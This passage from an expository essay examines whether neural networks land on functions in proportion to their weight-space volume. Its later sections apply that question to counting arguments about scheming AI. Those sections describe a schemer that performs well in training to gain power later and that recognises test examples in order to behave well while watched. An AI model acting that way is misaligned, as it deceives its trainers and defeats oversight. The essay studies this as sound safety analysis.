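The remaining error almost always makes the estimate too low. The estimator is correct on average, so the chance that it overestimates the volume by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰ or more is at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Any estimate is therefore a very safe lower bound, and a larger estimate is more accurate. Importance sampling raised the estimates substantially, but nobody knows how far they still are from the true volumes. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability of drawing weights in the trained network's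 neighbourhood was about one in 10^360,000,000.

### Poisoned networks and ordinary training

Scherlis and Belrose then compared two image networks with 3.4 million weights, trained on CIFAR-10. They trained one normally and the other with a poisoned loss, as in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. Both reached a low loss on the normal training images, but the poisoned network generalised worse and ended with a smaller local volume. The difference in volume appeared even when they measured behaviour only on the normal training images.

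For much of the training, however, the poisoned network had the larger local volume. Its volume fell below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps, around the time its performance on new images became much worse. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the poison first slowed learning and later forced the network to learn something more complicated. Local volume also fell during the normal training of both Pythia and the image network. A large local volume can therefore mean that a network has learned little, so it is a sign of good generalisation only among networks that fit the training data about equally well.

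### Local volume and the total volume of a function

Like the measurements by Huang and colleagues, local volume covers only one region of a function's volume, not the total. In the two-weight network abx, the settings that compute approximately 0.5x form two curved strips. The neighbourhood of a setting in one strip excludes the other strip and any part of its own strip that a straight line from the setting cannot reach without leaving the strip.

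In a large network, a local volume leaves out many more regions. Reordering the units in two hidden layers of 1,000 different units each gives about 10⁵¹³⁵ weight settings that compute the same function. This number is the same for good and bad networks if all their units are different, so it cancels when we compare them. But one kind of solution may also have many more regions than the other that are not reorderings of each other, and we cannot tell how many from local volumes.

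Local volume also includes too much, because the neighbourhood contains networks that behave slightly differently from the anchor. It is best understood as the volume of one cluster of similar functions.

The estimates also provide little evidence about redundancy. As Scherlis and Belrose tightened the cutoff, the volume shrank about as fast as it would if every weight mattered, which is faster than research on the learning coefficient would suggest. They attribute this to their measure of behaviour or to the Gaussian prior. The sampling method may also contribute, because a random direction nearly always has some steep component, even when many directions are completely flat.

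### More data and smaller regions

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) used the older version of the estimator, with a cutoff on the training loss, to study how volume depends on the amount of data. They trained networks on different fractions of MNIST, then measured the volume of the region around each one where the loss on a small training set stayed below 0.1.

With a training set of 60 images, the region around a network trained on just those images was larger than the region around one trained on all 60,000. Both networks fitted the 60 images, but the first scored about 67% on test images and the second about 98%. So a better solution exists even with 60 examples, but it occupies a smaller region, and training on those examples alone never reaches it. As more images are added, the large regions shrink rapidly or stop fitting the data, and the region that was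 small becomes the largest of those the researchers compared.

This contradicts the idea that larger regions always generalise better, but it fits the guarantees for guess and check, which also require enough examples to eliminate the bad functions. The regions measured by Fan and colleagues also contain settings that compute slightly different functions. New examples rule some of these out, so the regions shrink, whereas the volume of a correct function does not.

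Small regions do not in themselves make a network generalise well. Adding wrongly labelled images to the training data produced even smaller regions than adding correctly labelled ones, and wrong labels amounting to about 3% of the original data usually had a visible effect. For a fixed training set, methods designed to find flat regions led to larger regions and slightly better generalisation.

On image data, the longest distance from the trained network to the edge of its region fell approximately as a power of the number of training examples, across three orders of magnitude. The last column of the table below shows how much of that distance remains with ten times as much data.

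| Data and network | Test accuracy, 0.1% of the data | Test accuracy, all the data | Distance left after ten times more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 67.5% | 97.7% | 66% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 70.5% | 99.1% | 82% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 19.7% | 52.8% | 46% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 23.0% | 75.5% | 58% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 63.9% | 88.2% | 42% |

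Convolutional networks suit images better, and their regions shrink more slowly. For a network with 100,000 weights, shrinking the distance to 66% of its original value reduces the volume by more than 18,000 orders of magnitude.

The pattern did not hold on two other tasks, classifying points on a spiral and modular arithmetic (predicting the remainder of a sum after division by 97). With enough data, networks sometimes ended training in smaller regions than networks trained on even more data, though the differences were comparable to the variation between random starts. In modular arithmetic, training for 5,000 passes instead of 500 hardly changed the training loss, but the region shrank while test accuracy rose sharply.

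Fan and colleagues reply that small regions can still dominate if there are many of them. They are right, and this could also reconcile their result with the Yang group's finding that typical networks do especially well on tasks of this kind. But it makes the volume hypothesis hard to test with local measurements. Training that ends in a large region supports the hypothesis, but training that ends in a small one doesn't refute it, because there may be many such regions. Settling the question would require an estimate of their total volume.

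### How long the initial weights matter

If training reached each function with probability proportional to its volume, the size of the starting weights should matter only if it changes the volumes. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, varied this size by a factor of 25 in image networks trained on CIFAR-10. These networks use batch normalisation, which cancels almost any change in the overall size of the weights, so random draws should produce each function with nearly the same probability at every size.

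SGD did not always land where the volume is. With a low learning rate and batches of 128 images, a nine-layer network fitted more than 99.5% of the training images at every scale of starting weights, but its test accuracy was 85.0% with the smallest weights and 58.6% with the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 made almost no difference. At least one of these accuracies must be far from what random draws would give, so the training method can strongly affect which interpolating function a network learns.

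The two-unit network from the beginning shows how starting weights can still affect a network after training. Suppose its weights are continuous, its only training example is x = 1 with label 1, and one unit starts with a negative incoming weight. That unit outputs zero at x = 1, so neither of its weights affects the loss, and gradient descent never changes them. On negative inputs, the unit still adds the ramp it started with. Doubling its starting weights makes this ramp four times as steep, however long training lasts.

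Weight decay removes this influence by shrinking every weight slightly at each step. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, an idle weight falls to about e^(−ηλK) of its original size after K steps. In one experiment by Das and colleagues, ηλK was about 0.94, which would leave 39% of an idle weight. Test accuracy varied by 17.4 points across starting sizes. With five times the weight decay, less than 1% of an idle weight would remain, and the variation fell below one point.

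Adam and two related methods also reduced the variation, from 26.5 points to between 4 and 5, without weight decay. Noise from random batches helps too, but its accumulated effect grows as Kη²/b, where b is the batch size, so it is tiny at a low learning rate. Standard, well-tuned SGD with a high learning rate, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation eliminated the variation and reached 94.2% accuracy.

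Das and colleagues conclude that the preference for simplicity that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, not from the map from weights to functions at initialisation. Their experiments support the importance of regularisation, but this conclusion goes too far. Even the worst network scored far above the 10% expected from guessing. The map from weights to functions also stays the same throughout training, so a network can retain nothing of its starting weights and still be more likely to end at a function that many weight settings produce.

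A perfect sampler of a Gibbs distribution would lose that trace too. Weight decay also has a Bayesian interpretation, since a penalty on squared weights corresponds to a Gaussian prior. Well-regularised training may therefore be closer to a random draw than SGD with a low learning rate, but Das and colleagues did not estimate any volumes, so their experiments cannot show whether this is true.

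## Arguments about scheming AI that count functions or weights

The difference between counting functions and counting weight settings also matters in a dispute about whether future AI systems will deceive the people who train them. *Scheming AIs* (Joe Carlsmith, 2023) defines a schemer as an AI system that understands its training process and performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. Carlsmith estimates a roughly 25% chance that using standard methods to train a goal-directed system sophisticated enough to scheme would produce a schemer.

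### Many goals behind the same behaviour

Suppose developers reward a system for collecting gold coins during training. The system could do well because it wants gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. Few goals fit these descriptions. But a system with almost any long-term goal, such as making as many paperclips or staples as possible over all future time, could also collect the coins if it expected good performance to help it gain power later. Among systems that perform well, there seem to be far more schemers than non-schemers, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce a schemer.

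Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not fully accept it, because it treats SGD as if it were equally likely to pick any individual system. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the ratio is a poor guide to where Bob ate. Training can also select strongly enough to overcome a large imbalance. Even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, 100 training steps that each halved this ratio would bring it to one, and a large training run may have more than a million steps.

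Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the counting argument, in which the many ways of ending up with a schemer make scheming a serious possibility unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He admits this is "not especially principled". In a footnote, he adds that the space of goals needs a measure, not a simple count, and that on a real computer one could in principle count weight settings.

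### The same reasoning applied to overfitting

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay on the AI Optimists blog, that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks always overfit. They argued that a network that generalises must compute a fairly specific function, whereas networks that overfit are "free to do almost anything on unseen data points".

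One example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 functions from pairs to sums. About 10^430,096,561 of them fit a training set of 992 problems. A function chosen uniformly at random from those would get about one new problem in 20,000 right, yet real networks trained on this task generalise.

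Belrose and Pope argue that the counting argument for scheming fails because it relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favour any. The resulting probabilities depend on how one divides up the outcomes. A die lands on each face equally often because its makers designed it that way, not because it has six faces. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has a "goal slot" that could hold any goal while the rest of the network stayed the same. They see a goal as a way of describing behaviour, so they don't think training chooses from a list of possible goals. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at 0.1% or less.

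In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments to the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare among possible sequences to arise by chance. The comparison is fair to the strict argument, which leaves out selection, but less fair to Carlsmith, who discusses selection at length.

### Counting programs and weights

In the discussion below the essay, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger agreed that function space "really isn't the right space" for a counting argument, but denied that this discredits counting arguments in general. If the training data are points on a straight line, many functions pass through the points but depart from the line elsewhere. However, a program that computes the line is shorter than one that memorises the points, so it leaves more spare bits, as in the END-marker example.

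The theorems support Hubinger on this point. The bound of Buzaglo and colleagues implies that if the teacher probability is at least 2^−699, guess and check with 992 examples has at least a 95% chance of exceeding 50% accuracy. Any program of up to 699 bits meets this condition, and a suitable language could well express addition that briefly. Counting programs therefore predicts success on a task where counting functions predicts failure.

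However, this doesn't give us a valid counting argument for scheming. Hubinger accepted counting weight settings but thought that researchers don't understand weight space well enough to do it effectively. Belrose objected that a calculation using the actual distribution of initial weights would no longer rely on indifference, and so would hardly be a counting argument. That objection is partly about terminology, and the more important problem is that neither side calculated the volume of weight space that schemers occupy.

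### Simple goals and the machinery of scheming

The discussion resumed after the release of GPT-5 in 2025. One commenter asked what counting adds to the argument once simpler goals get more weight. Another replied that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin". A specification that begins "the goal is" and leaves the rest to random bits is shorter than one that names a particular goal, so a larger share of the possible programs fit it, although the goal it produces is arbitrary.

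We can estimate this roughly with Carlsmith's example of a network that knows 2⁵⁰ concepts, any of which could become its goal. Pointing to one of them takes about 50 bits, which Carlsmith considers negligible in a network with a trillion weights. Those bits are a negligible share of the network's capacity, but each bit that must take a particular value halves the volume. If a schemer can have any of the 2⁵⁰ goals and a non-schemer only one, the schemers gain a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, in volume.

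But a schemer also has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal, and to watch for a chance to stop behaving well. If the machinery for this requires 60 additional bits to take particular values, non-schemers have about 1,000 times as much volume as schemers. If it requires only 40, schemers have about 1,000 times as much as non-schemers. The commenter who defended counting argued that any powerful AI system must already be able to plan and deceive, so the additional machinery might be small. Carlsmith expects the extra reasoning to hurt a schemer more than a simpler goal helps it, but he is comparing performance in training, not volume. The calculation also assumes a goal slot, an idea Belrose and Pope reject.

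### Random chords and random transformers

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to renew the objection to indifference. The paradox concerns an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and a randomly chosen chord of that circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random anywhere in the circle. The probability that an AI system has friendly goals likewise depends on which possibilities one treats as equally likely.

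One reader responded by proposing to count all the weight settings, at a fixed numerical precision, that would make an enormous transformer superintelligent. The reader expected a vanishingly small fraction of these to produce a friendly system. The essay's author found this a more reasonable starting point but replied that very few of the DNA sequences for organisms at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet it is not hard to create a selection process that does. The selection process is what matters, and the author thinks nobody knows how hard it is to create one that reliably produces safe AI systems.

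Specifying a prior over weights removes the ambiguity in Bertrand's paradox, at least for guess and check. But a function's share of the weight volume before training is the wrong fraction to use, because it ignores the training data. A 100-bit teacher may have a share of only 2^−100, yet after 1,000 examples, functions with an error of 10% or more very probably make up less than 2% of the volume that still fits. A tiny initial share is therefore weak evidence about what survives training. This result applies only to inputs from the training distribution, but the worry about scheming is mostly about other inputs.

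### Two functions that agree throughout training

Under the guarantee from Buzaglo and colleagues, a network is equivalent to the teacher if the two agree on the data distribution, even if they differ elsewhere. If every training and test input is positive in the two-unit network with 81 weight settings, then ReLU(x), |x| and x are equivalent, so the teacher probability is 14/81 whichever of them is the intended function. After the single example x = 1 with label 1, guess and check always returns a function with zero error on this distribution.

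On negative inputs, however, 71% of the settings that fit the data are right if the intended function is ReLU(x), but only 14% are right if it is |x|. The teacher probability and the guarantee are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which function people wanted.

A schemer that never misbehaves on the training distribution also has zero error. Its weight settings therefore add to the teacher probability, so a large volume of schemers would strengthen the guarantee.

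The same thing happens in the larger running example, where the student has 20 inputs and the teacher has five units per hidden layer. Suppose one input is 0 throughout training and becomes 1 once people use the system. The five weights from this input to the copying units no longer have to match the teacher's, so the number of constraints falls from 6,111 to 6,106 and the bound falls by about 140 examples. But with four-bit weights, fewer than one in a million of these copies has the teacher's values for all five weights. The others may respond to the changed input in ways that nobody chose. This need not be scheming, but it shows that redundancy can help a network generalise on the training distribution while leaving its behaviour elsewhere to chance.

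A guarantee of less than 10% error would not rule out a schemer that misbehaved on one in a million inputs from the training distribution. For a 100-bit teacher, lowering the permitted error from 10% to one in a million raises the sufficient number of examples from 804 to about 80 million.

A trained system can also learn the wrong function when two functions agree in training. A later comment on Belrose and Pope's essay describes a 2023 experiment by Langosco and coauthors, in which an agent learned to play a video game with a coin always at the right-hand edge of the level. The agent learned to go right rather than to collect the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem, although countless strange strategies would also have fitted the new examples. This result is encouraging for ordinary errors of generalisation. Adding examples would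 help against a schemer only if the schemer misbehaved in some of them, and a schemer that recognised them as tests would behave well.

### The volumes someone would have to know

To find the probability that guess and check returns a schemer, we would need the total volume of schemers among the weight settings that fit the training data, and the total volume of everything else that fits. Carlsmith's estimate of 25% corresponds to odds of 1 to 3, and Belrose and Pope's estimate of 0.1% to odds of 1 to 999. These odds differ by a factor of 333, which is about 8 bits, or two four-bit weights. The estimates rest on somewhat different assumptions, and neither comes from a volume calculation, but such a calculation would have to be precise enough to detect a difference this small to tell them apart. In the running example with scale factors, combining two ways of neutralising spare units removed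 about 990 constraints, worth nearly 4,000 bits.

A large number of scheming functions would not be enough to show that training is likely to produce one, because each could occupy very little volume in weight space. In the tanh networks that Mingard and colleagues studied, the number of functions rose with complexity about as fast as the volume of each function fell, so the two effects roughly balanced.

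Belrose and Pope's one argument about volume is that networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change, while a schemer must change its behaviour drastically when it sees subtle signs of a real opportunity. This is some reason to expect schemers to have less volume. But the evidence for this bias comes largely from random networks and simple tasks, and any capable language model must already respond sharply to small changes, such as the word "not" in an instruction.

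Current measurements can't supply the totals either. Each local-volume estimate in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, which Belrose co-wrote, covers only one region of weight space. Even exact totals would apply only to random draws. For a system trained by gradient descent, we would also need to know whether training reaches schemers more or less often than random draws do.
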